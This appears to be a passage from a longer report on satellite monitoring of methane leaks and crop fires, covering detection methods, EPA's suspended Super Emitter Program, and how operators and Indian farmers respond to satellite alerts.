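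Růžička and colleagues also tried giving the network the wind and the location of each image. A single network with both inputs raised only 2,403 false alarms, but the team left location out of the working version because the network could learn to predict leaks where analysts had found them before and do badly in new places. Targeting models trained on inspection records have a similar weakness.

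Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have built another detector for EMIT images, MAPL-EMIT. Batchu and Conserva (2026) explain in *Mapping global methane emissions from space with deep learning* that there are too few labelled plumes to train such a model. The developers therefore simulated 3.6 million plumes and inserted them into real images, so they knew exactly where the gas was and where it came from. MAPL-EMIT found 84 percent of the plumes that NASA's experts had marked in about 1,100 images, and roughly 50 percent more that looked plausible.

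To estimate false positives, the MAPL-EMIT developers ran the model on 20,000 images in which NASA expected few plumes. According to *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026), 355 of the detections were probably real and 1,158 remained unconfirmed, or fewer than one unconfirmed detection per ten images. The UN network raised between seven and eight per image. These figures don't show which detector is better, because Růžička and colleagues counted every UN network detection that analysts had not marked, whereas the MAPL-EMIT developers first excluded those that a further check suggested were real.

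### Turning a plume into kilograms an hour

An image shows how much methane was in the air at one moment. Regulators usually need the rate of release. The 2024 US rule, for example, covers "super-emitter events", releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour from an oil or gas site. Carbon Mapper converts one into the other with

Q = M × U / L

where Q is the emission rate, M is the mass of methane in the plume, U is the wind speed and L is the length of the plume.

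Suppose a plume covers 100 of Tanager-1's pixels, each 30 metres square, with an average score of 1,000. That is about 0.6 kilograms of extra methane per pixel, or 60 kilograms altogether. The plume is 600 metres long and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, so gas takes 200 seconds to travel its length. The site therefore released the 60 kilograms in the last 200 seconds, a rate of 0.3 kilograms a second, or 1,080 kilograms an hour.

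The wind speed is a weak point in this calculation because Carbon Mapper takes it from a weather model, not from an instrument at the site. The model's grid squares are 3 kilometres across in the United States and 9 kilometres across elsewhere. Any error in the wind speed causes a proportional error in the emission rate. If the wind in the example was really 4 metres a second, the site was releasing 1,440 kilograms an hour. If the model's wind speed were a third too high, a leak of 90 kilograms an hour would be calculated as 120 and count as a super-emitter event.

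Carbon Mapper publishes a margin of error with each emission rate. The margins that Duren and colleagues report for single plumes are mostly between 10 and 20 percent, but the true uncertainty may be larger. For the first plume that Tanager-1 detected, over a waste dump in Karachi, their paper gives 1,224 kilograms an hour in the text and 1,600 in a caption, a difference larger than the margin of error on either figure.

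### Pixel size, detection limits and return visits

A leak is easier to detect in a small pixel than in a large one. TROPOMI, a European instrument that maps methane worldwide, has pixels of about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometres. Each covers over 20,000 times as much ground as a Tanager-1 pixel, so the gas from one leaking tank barely changes the reading. Instruments like TROPOMI are good at measuring a region's total emissions, while those with small pixels can pick out individual sites but cover less of the Earth on each pass.

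Most of the figures below come from Duren and colleagues. Sentinel-2's revisit time is from *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* (2021).

| Instrument | Pixel | Smallest leak it can reliably detect | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | about 5.5 × 3.5 km | 8,000 kg an hour or more | about daily |
| MethaneSAT | 110 × 400 m | built mainly for regional totals | none since June 2025 |
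| EMIT | 60 m | about 1,000 kg an hour | irregular |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | large leaks only | 2 to 10 days |
| GHGSat (12 satellites) | 25 m | about 120 to 180 kg an hour | frequent, at chosen sites |
| Tanager-1 | 30 m | about 64 to 126 kg an hour (predicted) | 2 to 5 days for one site, longer for a region |

Sentinel-2 has the smallest pixels in the table, but it was built to photograph land and records only a few broad bands of infrared, so it can detect only very strong methane plumes. The UN runs a separate set of machine-learning detectors on images from Sentinel-2 and a similar satellite, Landsat, at locations it already monitors.

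Detection limits also change with the weather and the ground. For a given instrument, the smallest detectable leak grows in proportion to wind speed, because wind thins the plume. The Tanager-1 figures are for fairly bright ground and a wind of 3 metres a second. At 6 metres a second they would double, to between 128 and 252 kilograms an hour.

To estimate the share of leaks a satellite finds, Duren and colleagues multiply three fractions: the share of emitters large enough to detect, the share of sites the satellite covers, and the share it observes while they are emitting. If those were 80, 50 and 25 percent, the satellite would find 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of the leaks. That 10 percent is only the detection part of p, the chance of being caught.

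More satellites mainly improve the second and third fractions. Tanager-2 launched on 1 October 2026 and was returning images five weeks later (Schmeisser and Gordon, 2026, *The More We Look, the More We Find*). Planet Labs plans a constellation of four.

### Testing satellites against known releases

Researchers can measure a satellite's accuracy by releasing a known amount of gas as the satellite passes overhead. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection*, published in 2023, describes a test in which five teams examined satellite images without knowing how much gas the researchers had released. The teams correctly identified 71 percent of the emissions, which ranged from 200 to 7,200 kilograms an hour.

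A much larger test appeared in *Nature* in 2026. During 2025, researchers released methane 481 times at a Stanford University site in Casa Grande, Arizona, timing the releases to passes by 11 government, non-profit and commercial satellites. Fifteen teams in nine countries then judged from each image whether there was a plume and how much gas it contained. Heath (2026) reports in *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* that the instruments built to measure methane detected nearly all the plumes released on clear days. With few clouds and moderate wind, the smallest leaks they could reliably detect ranged from about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour, depending on the instrument. The best can therefore detect leaks below the 100-kilogram threshold in the US rule, and others will miss some above it.

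Adam Brandt, the study's senior author, said the results should give regulators and methane producers "a lot of confidence". They largely show that satellites can detect a large methane leak. But the releases all took place at one site in Arizona, and leaks are harder to detect over snow, dark forest or open sea. Judging images of a test site is also easier than searching full satellite images, in which cities, roads and rivers can cause false alarms.

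### What a single image cannot show

A plume image shows only recently released gas. Carbon Mapper cuts plumes off 2,500 metres from their source, partly to avoid counting gas from other sites, and a wind of 3 metres a second carries gas that far in about 14 minutes. A site leaking 1,080 kilograms an hour would therefore produce the same image whether the leak lasted an hour and released about a tonne or lasted 30 days and released nearly 780 tonnes.

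Repeated observations can narrow down how long a leak lasted and how much methane it released. On 9 October 2024, Tanager-1 detected a leaking pipeline in the Permian Basin, the oil field under western Texas and south-eastern New Mexico, and estimated its rate at 7,100 kilograms an hour. Aircraft surveying the same area saw the leak on all seven of their passes between 1 and 10 October, at an average of 4,200 kilograms an hour, which adds up to about 1,000 tonnes over the ten days. Few leaks are observed this often, and many stop and start. Of the sources that Tanager-1 has detected more than once, only about 30 percent were emitting at least half the time.

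An image without a plume does not rule out a leak. Carbon Mapper records a "null detect" when it has a reasonably clear view of a known source and finds nothing, which means any release at that moment was below the detection limit. Smaller leaks matter because there are so many of them. Sources above 100 kilograms an hour produce 20 to 80 percent of methane emissions in the major US oil and gas basins, depending on the region, so in some places most of the gas comes from smaller leaks that satellites like Tanager-1 would seldom see.

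These instruments need sunlight, so they cannot detect releases at night, and an operator that can choose when to vent gas could do it then. Clouds also block them, although small pixels help. In the Amazon's rainy season, a satellite with 30-metre pixels should get a clear view of about 10 percent of the ground, compared with less than 0.1 percent for one whose pixels are over 2 kilometres wide. The sea is dark in infrared, so Tanager-1 has to line up with the sun's reflection to detect methane there. It has detected plumes from offshore platforms this way, but as of late 2025 Carbon Mapper had not begun mapping them routinely.

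Attribution, deciding which facility and company a detection belongs to, may be the hardest step to do from space. Tanager-1 can place the origin of a plume to within about 30 metres, and Carbon Mapper can request pictures from other satellites that show objects less than a metre across. Those pictures may show a tank or a compressor, but not who owns it. If two companies run tanks 40 metres apart, the estimated origin could fall on either, and someone has to check ownership records or visit. Attribution is harder still in crowded fields, where plumes from neighbouring sites can merge downwind. One Tanager-1 image of a Russian oil and gas region showed 13 plumes in a square 20 kilometres across. MAPL-EMIT was trained on overlapping plumes so that it could separate them and trace each to its source, but even perfect separation would give only the source's location, not its owner.

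### The Permian Basin total

The Environmental Defense Fund, a US non-profit, launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 to measure total methane emissions from whole oil and gas fields, including sources too small for detectors of single leaks to pick up. The group lost contact with the $88 million satellite after about 15 months, as Inside Climate News reported in *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*.

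Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* that oil and gas operations in the Permian Basin released 408 tonnes of methane an hour, with a likely range of 303 to 516. EPA's official inventory lists 104 tonnes an hour, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*. Inventories like this multiply counts of equipment and activity by typical emission rates, so they can miss a burst pipeline or an unlit flare.

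EPA told Gizmodo that the satellite's observations don't overlap in time with any emissions data it has published. The objection is partly fair. The inventory that Williams and colleagues used is for 2020, their observations run from May 2024 to May 2025, and satellite estimates from 2019 and 2020 were generally lower than theirs. The satellite also measured total methane, so the researchers had to estimate the share from oil and gas using inventories and Carbon Mapper's detections. But even the low end of their range is nearly three times EPA's figure, and recent estimates from TROPOMI are similar to theirs. In March 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked eight oil companies in the basin for their own emissions estimates and how they had measured them.

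The total can't support a case against any of those companies, because the finest unit on MethaneSAT's emissions map is a square 4 kilometres wide. The map can show differences between jurisdictions. Williams and colleagues estimated that operators on the Texas side of the basin lost methane equal to 3.1 percent of the gas they marketed, compared with 1.3 percent on the New Mexico side. The gap was just as large within the Delaware sub-basin, which crosses the state line, with losses of 2.8 percent in Texas and 1.0 percent in New Mexico. State rules are a plausible reason. New Mexico requires operators to get their losses below 2 percent by 2026, and TROPOMI data show that the state's losses fell from 4.5 percent in 2019 to 2.1 percent in 2023.

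## What operators do when a methane alert names them

No company has to answer for a methane total covering a whole oil field, but in March 2024 EPA published a rule that required operators to respond when a large plume was traced to one of their sites, such as a compressor station. Under the rule's Super Emitter Program, outside groups could report large methane releases to EPA, which checked the reports and forwarded them to the operators. The first reports date from January 2025. EPA suspended the program that July and proposed abolishing it in October 2026, so most of the evidence on how operators respond comes from other programs, where an alert has different legal force or none.

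### How a report became a notification

According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any organisation, including a community group, could apply to become a certified notifier. An applicant had to submit its procedures for reviewing and storing data, a quality management plan and the CV of the official who would certify its reports. It could use only EPA-approved technology on a satellite, aircraft or other mobile platform, and it had to reapply if it changed the technology significantly. The rule provided no money for this work, which probably limited the program to groups that already had instruments or a donor.

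*EPA's Super Emitter Program* (Marsh, 2024) reported that by October 2024, seven months after EPA published the rule, no group had applied to become a certified notifier and EPA had sent no notifications. Carbon Mapper then became the first certified notifier. It surveyed the area around Bakersfield, California, from the air on 9 and 10 January 2025 and reported seven super-emitter events, according to *Don't Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*, a sales page from Qube, a company that makes methane monitors.

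A notifier had to report a detection within 15 calendar days. The report had to give the location, the estimated emission rate and its uncertainty, and, if available, the owner or operator of any oil or gas facility within 50 metres. According to EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program*, the agency accepted a report if it was complete and contained nothing EPA found inaccurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty". EPA then sent it to the operator and posted it on a public map without the operator's name. Nobody had to visit the site first, so the operator received an unconfirmed detection.

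Once notified, the operator had five days to start investigating and 15 to report its findings. If an aircraft detected a plume on 1 March, the notifier could wait until 16 March to report it. If EPA then took two days to review the notification, the operator would hear on 18 March. It could wait until 23 March, 22 days after the flight, to start investigating, and until 2 April to file its report.

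Many releases would have stopped before a crew arrived three weeks after the flight. Cusworth (2026) cites a study of two compressor stations in New York where super-emitter events lasted 30 minutes on average, although a significant minority lasted over five hours. Two stations are a small sample, and the Permian Basin pipeline leak that Tanager-1 detected in October 2024 lasted more than a week. Still, an operator whose crew found nothing could well have been telling the truth.

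### The operator's reply

Every company that received a notification had to answer it, even if it owned nothing that EPA's methane standards covered. A company with no oil or gas facility within 50 metres of the coordinates only had to say so. The radius allowed for error in the estimated location. If two companies ran tanks 40 metres apart and the estimated origin fell midway between them, the notifier was supposed to list both, and both had to investigate.

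EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic* shows that the form's questions depended on what the company found. A company that had found the source described it and gave its current status. A company that had regulated equipment but had not found the source answered questions about its search. A contractor could prepare the report, but a company official had to sign it. If the release was continuing at the deadline, the company had to file an update within five business days after it ended.

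The rule required a repair only if the leaking equipment came under certain EPA standards. Otherwise the company's duty was to investigate and report.

EPA added an operator's name to the public map after the operator's own report confirmed it. If no report arrived by the deadline, EPA intended to post the name it reasonably believed to be correct. A company therefore could not avoid publicity by staying silent, and one that EPA had wrongly identified had good reason to reply quickly.

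### Claiming an error

An operator that disputed a notification could claim a "demonstrable error" on the same form and attach its evidence. EPA's *How can owner/operators submit demonstrable error claims* lists the grounds the agency may consider: the event never happened, the emissions were below 100 kilograms an hour, the notifier had not used the technology it named, or the notifier had knowingly given the wrong date. Failing to find the source did not by itself prove an error.

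Without that last condition, an operator could have cancelled almost any notification by waiting for the release to stop. But the condition made the claim much easier to support for companies with good instruments than for those without. An operator with a continuous monitor beside its tanks could produce readings from the hour of the flight. One with a wind gauge might be able to show that the weather model had overestimated the wind and that the leak was below the threshold. A small producer whose crew arrived weeks later could show little more than that the site was no longer leaking.

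EPA expected to decide most claims within three months. Meanwhile, the event stayed on the map, marked as disputed and apparently with the operator's name attached, since EPA published operators' reports as it received them. If EPA accepted the claim, it removed the event. If it rejected the claim, the operator could ask for another review, which might include a site visit.

EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer* still has the notifications and replies that the agency received before the suspension. The error process had little time to build a record because only about six months passed between the first reports and the suspension. Notifiers may also have made fewer mistakes to protect their reputations, since EPA would publicly mark an error claim as accepted.

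### What the industry objected to

Trade groups were contesting the notification system before any notifications had gone out. In July 2024 GPA Midstream, which represents companies that process and transport gas, petitioned EPA over a related rule that required operators' annual emissions reports to include releases found by notifiers. GPA complained that no rule explained how EPA would judge a claimed error, how an operator could ask for a decision or how long the decision would take. It wanted EPA to presume that a notification was wrong whenever the operator reported an error, so that the release would not count in the operator's annual figures.

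That presumption would have let the accused company decide its own case, and EPA refused to reopen the issue. By December 2024, EPA had posted guidance on error claims that answered GPA's questions about procedure but left EPA wide discretion over the evidence.

Other petitions challenged the threshold of 100 kilograms an hour. In the annual reports, a release counted if it reached that rate at any moment. The American Petroleum Institute and another trade group asked EPA to count releases from certain kinds of equipment only if they stayed above the threshold for an hour. Some companies had pointed out in earlier comments that a very short release could exceed the threshold and still involve little gas. A five-minute release at 100 kilograms an hour amounts to about 8 kilograms.

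EPA replied that nobody had shown such short releases to be common. A plume also needs time to form before a remote instrument can measure it, and an aircraft is very unlikely to pass during those few minutes. This is a good answer for five-minute releases but not for half-hour releases, which were the average length at the New York compressor stations. An aircraft could well detect those, and a one-hour minimum would exclude them. The bigger problem with the minimum is that one image cannot show how long a release lasted, so EPA would have had to rely on the operator's records to decide whether the release counted.

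Companies have also objected to being accused publicly. Antoine Halff, co-founder of the methane-tracking firm Kayrros, said some companies saw it as naming and shaming when outsiders identified emissions around their sites (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, Politico, 2026). Under the federal program, any advocacy group could in principle start an official process against a company, but EPA decided which groups to certify and which instruments they could use. EPA also reviewed each report and withheld the company's name until the company had a chance to answer.

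Wrong attribution is a more practical complaint. Notifiers had to explain to EPA how they would identify and verify owners, and a company with nothing near the coordinates could clear itself with a short reply. The reply still took time, and it was due by the same deadline as everyone else's.

The cost of the Super Emitter Program is hard to separate from that of the rest of the 2024 rule. The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA, 2025) told EPA that the program needed revision, along with requirements for flares, valves, storage tanks and other equipment. EPA expects its October 2026 proposal to save $45 billion across the whole package, but its fact sheet gives no separate figure for the program.

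### Suspension and proposed repeal

EPA suspended the program on 31 July 2025 with an interim rule, *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025), which took effect before the public could comment. The rule delayed "future implementation" until 22 January 2027. It also excused EPA from deciding on new detection technologies for the program until then.

The agency confirmed the suspension that December in *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025), citing "unanticipated difficulties and concerns" in running a novel program. Many industry commenters supported the delay. Opponents expected more pollution and said that Tribes would lose useful information about large leaks. One accused EPA of relying on speculation and isolated incidents and having no data showing that the program was unworkable.

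EPA answered that it had learned things from running the program that it could not have known when it wrote the 2024 rule. That is a legitimate reason to change course, but in its discussion of the program EPA did not describe a specific difficulty or say how many notifications were wrong. It also said it could not estimate the delay's effect on emissions because it lacked data about the events.

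EPA also replied that anyone can still tell the agency about a release at any time. This is true, but under the suspension operators no longer had a duty to investigate and respond.

On 27 October 2026 EPA proposed to rescind the program and the requirement for states to set up their own versions. In its fact sheet, EPA cites unspecified legal concerns, questions whether the program is necessary, and says that other practices already give operators timely information about large releases. EPA held a hearing on 16 and 17 November and is taking comments until 16 December, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*. The suspension ends on 22 January 2027, and the program will then formally resume unless EPA has completed the repeal or extended the delay.

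### What follows an alert elsewhere

According to Colman et al., California runs the only methane enforcement program in the United States that uses satellites. The state identifies plumes, alerts the operators and tracks what they do. By late October 2026 the program had helped resolve 50 large leaks, up from 10 in its first six months, according to a Governor's Office release reprinted by Newsroom America as *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026). In one case in late August, an operator in the Midway-Sunset oil field traced a plume to a flange on top of a storage tank and repaired it the same day.

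The Governor's Office released those figures on the day of the federal proposal, to draw a contrast with it, and did not say how many alerts the state had sent. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether 50 resolved leaks is a good result. Thirty of the 50 were at landfills, which the federal program did not cover.

Carbon Mapper also contacts companies directly. In the first ten months of 2026 it sent 460 notices to companies with super-emitting sites in 13 states, and about half of the recipients responded. Riley Duren, its chief executive, told Politico that states use different incentives and punishments to get leaks fixed, that many lack staff, and that the lack of a national policy doesn't help.

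The UN's Methane Alert and Response System had a much lower response rate, 12 percent in 2025. It sends alerts to 24 national and nine subnational governments, and each government has to find the right official, identify the operator and contact it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote guidance for governments with the UN body that runs the system. The guidance divides the job into five steps, starting with receiving, assigning and classifying the alert and then notifying the operator. The IEA calls the response rate "relatively low" but says that alerts have led to successful repairs in several countries.

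The 12 percent figure therefore depends on both how many alerts governments pass on and how many of those operators answer. If governments passed on 40 percent of alerts and operators answered 30 percent of those, the overall rate would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent. It would also be 12 percent if governments passed on only 12 percent and operators answered all of them. Pressure on companies would be part of the remedy in the first case, but in the second the only remedy would be getting governments to forward more alerts.

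The European Union is postponing much of the effect of its methane regulation, which includes penalties. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay to rules on how oil and gas companies monitor and report emissions, and it allowed countries to suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year postponement. Supporters of the delay cite the energy crisis caused by the war in Iran, although the Commission has said the rules pose no risk to energy security or affordability. Jutta Paulus, a German Green member of the Parliament, argued that delay makes gas scarcer because leaked gas never reaches the market.

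New Mexico's Environmental Improvement Board scheduled a hearing for 1 to 8 December 2026 on a proposed rule that would require companies to find and fix major methane leaks, according to *Tell EIB*, a Sierra Club appeal for public support of the rule. By 2031, the rule would also end methane releases from most gas-powered process controllers, which regulate equipment at a site.

### Do penalties explain the responses?

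The pattern fits the deterrence model. California can enforce its rules and reports repairs, notices with uneven legal backing get answers about half the time, and UN alerts mostly go unanswered. But the three figures are not directly comparable, because California counts resolved leaks, Carbon Mapper counts replies from companies, and the UN rate depends partly on governments. Replies are also an unreliable measure of repairs, since a company can do either without the other.

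The places also differ in ways unrelated to the penalty for ignoring an alert. A state that writes strict methane rules probably already has inspectors who know the operators, and its operators probably already have repair crews and leak-detection cameras. These would speed up repairs even if the state never fined anyone.

Some operators repair leaks without the threat of a penalty. Carbon Mapper says it reported the October 2024 Permian pipeline leak to a state agency and the federal government, which told the operator, and the operator repaired it voluntarily. EPA had not yet certified any notifier. The leak was losing about 7,000 kilograms of saleable gas an hour, so the operator had a commercial reason to fix it. A smaller leak at a remote well might cost more to repair than the gas is worth, and a penalty would matter more there.

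Leaks that stop on their own can make any program look successful. Suppose a faulty tank vents 40 percent of the time and nobody repairs it. A satellite that passes over once after the alert has a 60 percent chance of seeing no plume. If the passes are independent, the chance of seeing no plume is about 22 percent for three passes in a row and about 8 percent for five. One clear image is therefore weak evidence that an intermittent source has been repaired. A clear image is much stronger evidence for the Permian pipeline, because aircraft had seen that leak on all seven of their passes.

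New Mexico could provide a better test if it adopts its rule. It shares the Delaware sub-basin with Texas, and the geology and many of the companies there are presumably similar on both sides of the border. Carbon Mapper could compare how often operators in each state fixed the leaks it told them about, before and after the rule took effect. If the repair rate rose in New Mexico and stayed the same in Texas, the rule would be the most likely explanation. Choosing at random which notices mention a penalty would be an even better test.

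### Plumes missing from operators' reports

Satellite detections can also check self-reported data. Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project, two campaign groups, compared public satellite data for the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin with operators' reports to the state between January 2025 and April 2026. They linked 166 super-emitter events to 121 facilities, according to Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026), published on a website the two groups help run. A third of the plumes exceeded 500 kilograms an hour.

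Companies in New Mexico have to report excess emissions to the state's environment department. Only 2 percent of the plumes from facilities with air permits overlapped with such a report, which is at most about three of the 166 plumes. Operators also report the gas they vent or burn off in flares. Only 10 percent of the plumes from facilities that had filed this data matched a significant venting or flaring event on the same day. Of the facilities that filed monthly totals, 47 percent reported venting no gas that month.

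*New Mexico Super Emitter Program Would Hold Oil & Gas Accountable* (Sackett, 2026), written for Earthworks, concludes that self-reporting is not working. The groups want the state to adopt the rule, so they have an interest in finding a large reporting gap, and part of it may have innocent explanations. Some releases might have stayed within permit limits, and the groups might have linked some plumes to the wrong facility. Short releases could have ended before anyone on site noticed them, although infrared camera footage at six of the 121 facilities suggested that emissions lasted longer than the satellite observed.

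The zeros are harder to explain away, but they don't prove that anyone lied. An operator that doesn't know about a leak will report the same figure as one that is hiding it. Alerts help to separate the two. If a company receives a dated image of a plume over its compressor station and still reports zero for that month, it can't say that it didn't know. If New Mexico relies on operators' own figures to enforce its 2 percent limit on gas losses, unreported releases could make a company look compliant when it isn't.

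The gap also bears on EPA's argument that operators already get timely information about large releases. If they did, many of these events should have appeared in their reports. Either operators were not getting the information or they were not reporting it, and EPA's proposal would remove a tool that addressed both problems.

Compressor stations, gas plants and pipelines accounted for 105 of these 166 events. Energy Transfer and Targa, both large pipeline and processing companies, had the largest shares of the observed emissions, at 21 and 13 percent. If other basins are similar, the cost of answering notifications would fall mainly on companies with staff to do it, and less on the family-owned wells that EPA emphasizes in its case for the proposal.

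### Preparing for the next alert

Companies outside the United States still receive alerts, and the industry has started to publish guidance on handling them. In November 2025, four months after EPA suspended its program, the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of major oil companies, published a step-by-step playbook for responding to notifications from the UN system, Carbon Mapper and local regulators (OGCI, 2025). OGCI wrote it for operators with little experience of such alerts, and it does not assume that they own infrared cameras, handheld lasers or continuous monitors. Most UN alerts get no response, and if companies can investigate an alert properly without that equipment, not having it is a weaker excuse for failing to reply.

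American consultants gave similar advice while the federal program was running or about to start. Trihydro told operators to decide in advance who would lead the response to a notification and what steps to take, because the deadlines were short. EPA offered operators an optional form for listing their facilities and contacts, so that a notification would not go to someone who had left the company or was on leave.

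Qube sold continuous monitoring as a way to find leaks before an outsider did. An operator that found its own leak had no duties under the Super Emitter Program, which applied only to reports from certified notifiers, as EPA confirmed in its answers to operators' questions. It could repair the leak without appearing on the public map. Such a repair is full compliance because it stops the methane, and regulators should want it even though the public never hears about it.

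The annual emissions reports had the opposite effect. Operators had to include large releases in these reports whether or not a notifier had seen them, so a company with a continuous monitor would have more to declare than a neighbour without one. The smaller producers' associations raised a version of this problem in their petition, saying that a continuous monitor needs a 24-hour average to measure a rate of 100 kilograms an hour with confidence. EPA rejected their request that it either allow for this or leave out releases detected by technology it did not accept for measuring emissions.

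## Crop fires in India lit after the satellite has passed

Tanager-1 returns to a given oil well only every few days, at times an operator would have to look up, but the satellites that India uses to count crop fires pass at about the same hours every day. Farmers in Punjab and Haryana, two states near Delhi, used to burn their fields in the early afternoon, when the last of the daytime satellites was overhead. Most of the large fires now burn later. The official count has dropped by about 90 percent since 2022, and much of that drop seems to come from the later burning.

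### Why farmers burn and what it can cost them

Nearly a million farmers in Punjab grow rice and then wheat on the same land. According to *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers* (2026), they have around 25 days between harvesting the rice and sowing the wheat to clear the stubble (the stalks and straw left in the field). Burning is the quickest and cheapest way to do it. One farmer in the article paid each of his labourers around Rs 7,000, or about $70, to clear the stubble by hand.

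India's National Green Tribunal, a court for environmental cases, banned crop residue burning in Punjab, Haryana and neighbouring states in 2015. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), the regulator for the air around Delhi, now issues the states binding orders on enforcement. In May 2026, CAQM (2026) approved a plan to eliminate rice stubble burning that year.

Officials who confirm a fire can charge the farmer "environmental compensation", effectively a fine. Since November 2024 it has been Rs 5,000 for a farm of less than two acres, Rs 10,000 for two to five acres and Rs 30,000 for larger farms. Police can also open a criminal case for disobeying a public official's order, and the state can put a "red entry" against the farmer's land in its records, which makes the land hard to sell or borrow against.

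### Counting fires by their heat

The Indian Agricultural Research Institute counts fires from 15 September to 30 November each year, using a protocol that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) developed for CAQM. The data come mainly from two kinds of instrument, MODIS and VIIRS, on four polar-orbiting satellites. These satellites circle from pole to pole while the Earth turns beneath them, so each one crosses a given place at roughly the same local time. The research group iFOREST says they pass over India between 10:30 am and 1:30 pm, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025).

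The software that finds fires in these readings uses a threshold algorithm, not machine learning. A fire gives off far more infrared light at wavelengths near 4 micrometres than warm soil does, so it can stand out even when it fills a tiny part of a pixel. The program flags a pixel if this signal is above a fixed value or exceeds that of the surrounding pixels by a set margin. MODIS pixels are about a kilometre wide and VIIRS pixels 375 metres, so several burning fields can count as one fire, and a small fire can be too weak to flag.

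None of this helps when a fire is lit after the satellite has passed. A straw fire lit at 5 pm usually burns out within hours, leaving no heat for the satellite to detect the next morning.

The sensors miss many fires even during the day. Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh (2025), in *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires*, checked the sensors against high-resolution images and found that they had detected seven of 169 fires. The researchers attribute this to coarse pixels and atmospheric interference as well as the limited number of passes, so better-timed passes would not detect every missing fire.

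### The move to late afternoon

Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and image the same region every few minutes, so they can show when fires burn. Three groups have used them to study fires in northern India, and their results agree closely.

ISRO researchers found that fire activity peaked at about 1:30 pm in 2020 and at about 5 pm in 2024, according to NASA. The iFOREST report, which used images taken every 15 minutes by Europe's Meteosat satellites, found that the share of Punjab's large farm fires occurring after 3 pm rose from 3 percent in 2021 to over 90 percent in 2024 and 2025. Most of Haryana's large fires have occurred after 3 pm since 2019. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at Morgan State University who works at a NASA centre, used a South Korean satellite that collects data every ten minutes. He found that most fires now burn between 4 and 6 pm,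 but used to start between 1 and 2 pm.

Geostationary images are coarse, so they are better evidence about large fires than small ones. But Jethva's data also show more fires in Punjab and Haryana in 2025 than in 2024, while the official count for each state fell by 53 percent, according to NDTV's *Farm Fires In Punjab, Haryana Lowest In 5 years*.

### How much burning really stopped

A burnt field stays dark after the fire is out, so a satellite that passes days later can still map it. Analysts compare the field's brightness in several bands of light with that of unburnt fields. The method doesn't depend on the hour of the fire, but a farmer can hide the burnt ground by ploughing quickly.

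Punjab's official fire count fell by 90 percent, from 49,922 in 2022 (as reported by Mathrubhumi) to 5,114 in 2025. Over the same period, iFOREST's maps from the Sentinel-2 satellites show that the burnt area fell by 37 percent, from 31,447 square kilometres to about 20,000. In Haryana, the burnt area fell by 25 percent between 2019 and 2025, though not steadily.

Punjab had about 63 hectares of burnt land for each fire counted by satellite in 2022 and about 390 in 2025. Farms did not grow sixfold in those three years, so the satellites were probably recording about a sixth as many fires for the same amount of burnt land.

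The burnt-area figures also have problems. Prokerala's *Punjab records 6,516 stubble-burning cases; 2,001 FIRs registered* (2026) gives the state's rice area as 32,870 square kilometres. If the area was similar in 2022, iFOREST's map implies that 96 percent of it burned that year, which is hard to believe. The 2025 share would be about 61 percent, while official estimates cited in Hindustan Times' *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026) put the share of straw that farmers burn at roughly a third. Some of the difference may come from farmers who remove part of the straw and burn the rest. Some is probably error, since Rafiuddin and colleagues rate their burnt-area method at around 75 percent accurate. If the error was similar every year, the 37 percent decline is still a better guide than the 90 percent one.

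The official estimate doesn't fit the official count either. A third of Punjab's rice land is about 1.1 million hectares. Divided among the 7,206 fires the institute counted in 2026, that would be about 150 hectares per fire, but the average farm in Punjab is under four hectares.

There is good reason to expect some real decline in burning. Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026) reports that the central government allocated Rs 37.3 billion between 2018 and 2025 for managing crop residue in four states. Punjab now has about 160,000 machines for this work and some 27,000 centres that rent them out. A one-third drop in burnt fields would be a respectable result for that spending.

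### Evasion or convenience

Satellite images show when farmers burn, but not why. Farmers have practical reasons to burn late in the day, when the dew has dried and the harvesters have finished, but these don't explain the shift to later fires because they applied equally in 2020, when fires peaked at 1:30 pm. Weather doesn't explain the shift well either, because it happened in Haryana at least two years before it did in Punjab, a neighbouring state with the same crops.

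Farmers may also be avoiding local officials. A farmer who only wanted to avoid a satellite that passes at 1:30 pm could burn at 2:30. A peak at 5 pm would fit farmers who also wait until officials have stopped work for the day. Both are legally evasion, but the motive matters for the remedy, because an evening satellite would not deter a farmer who mainly fears a patrol.

The deterrence model explains why it was so easy for farmers to burn later. Clearing a field by hand costs thousands of rupees, while delaying a fire by three hours costs almost nothing. A small expected penalty can therefore be enough to make farmers delay a fire but far too small to make them give it up.

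Midday enforcement may have made the smoke worse by pushing some burning into the evening. Some modelling cited by NASA suggests that evening fires cause a stronger overnight build-up of particles than early-afternoon fires, because the lowest layer of the atmosphere is shallower at night and its winds are weaker.

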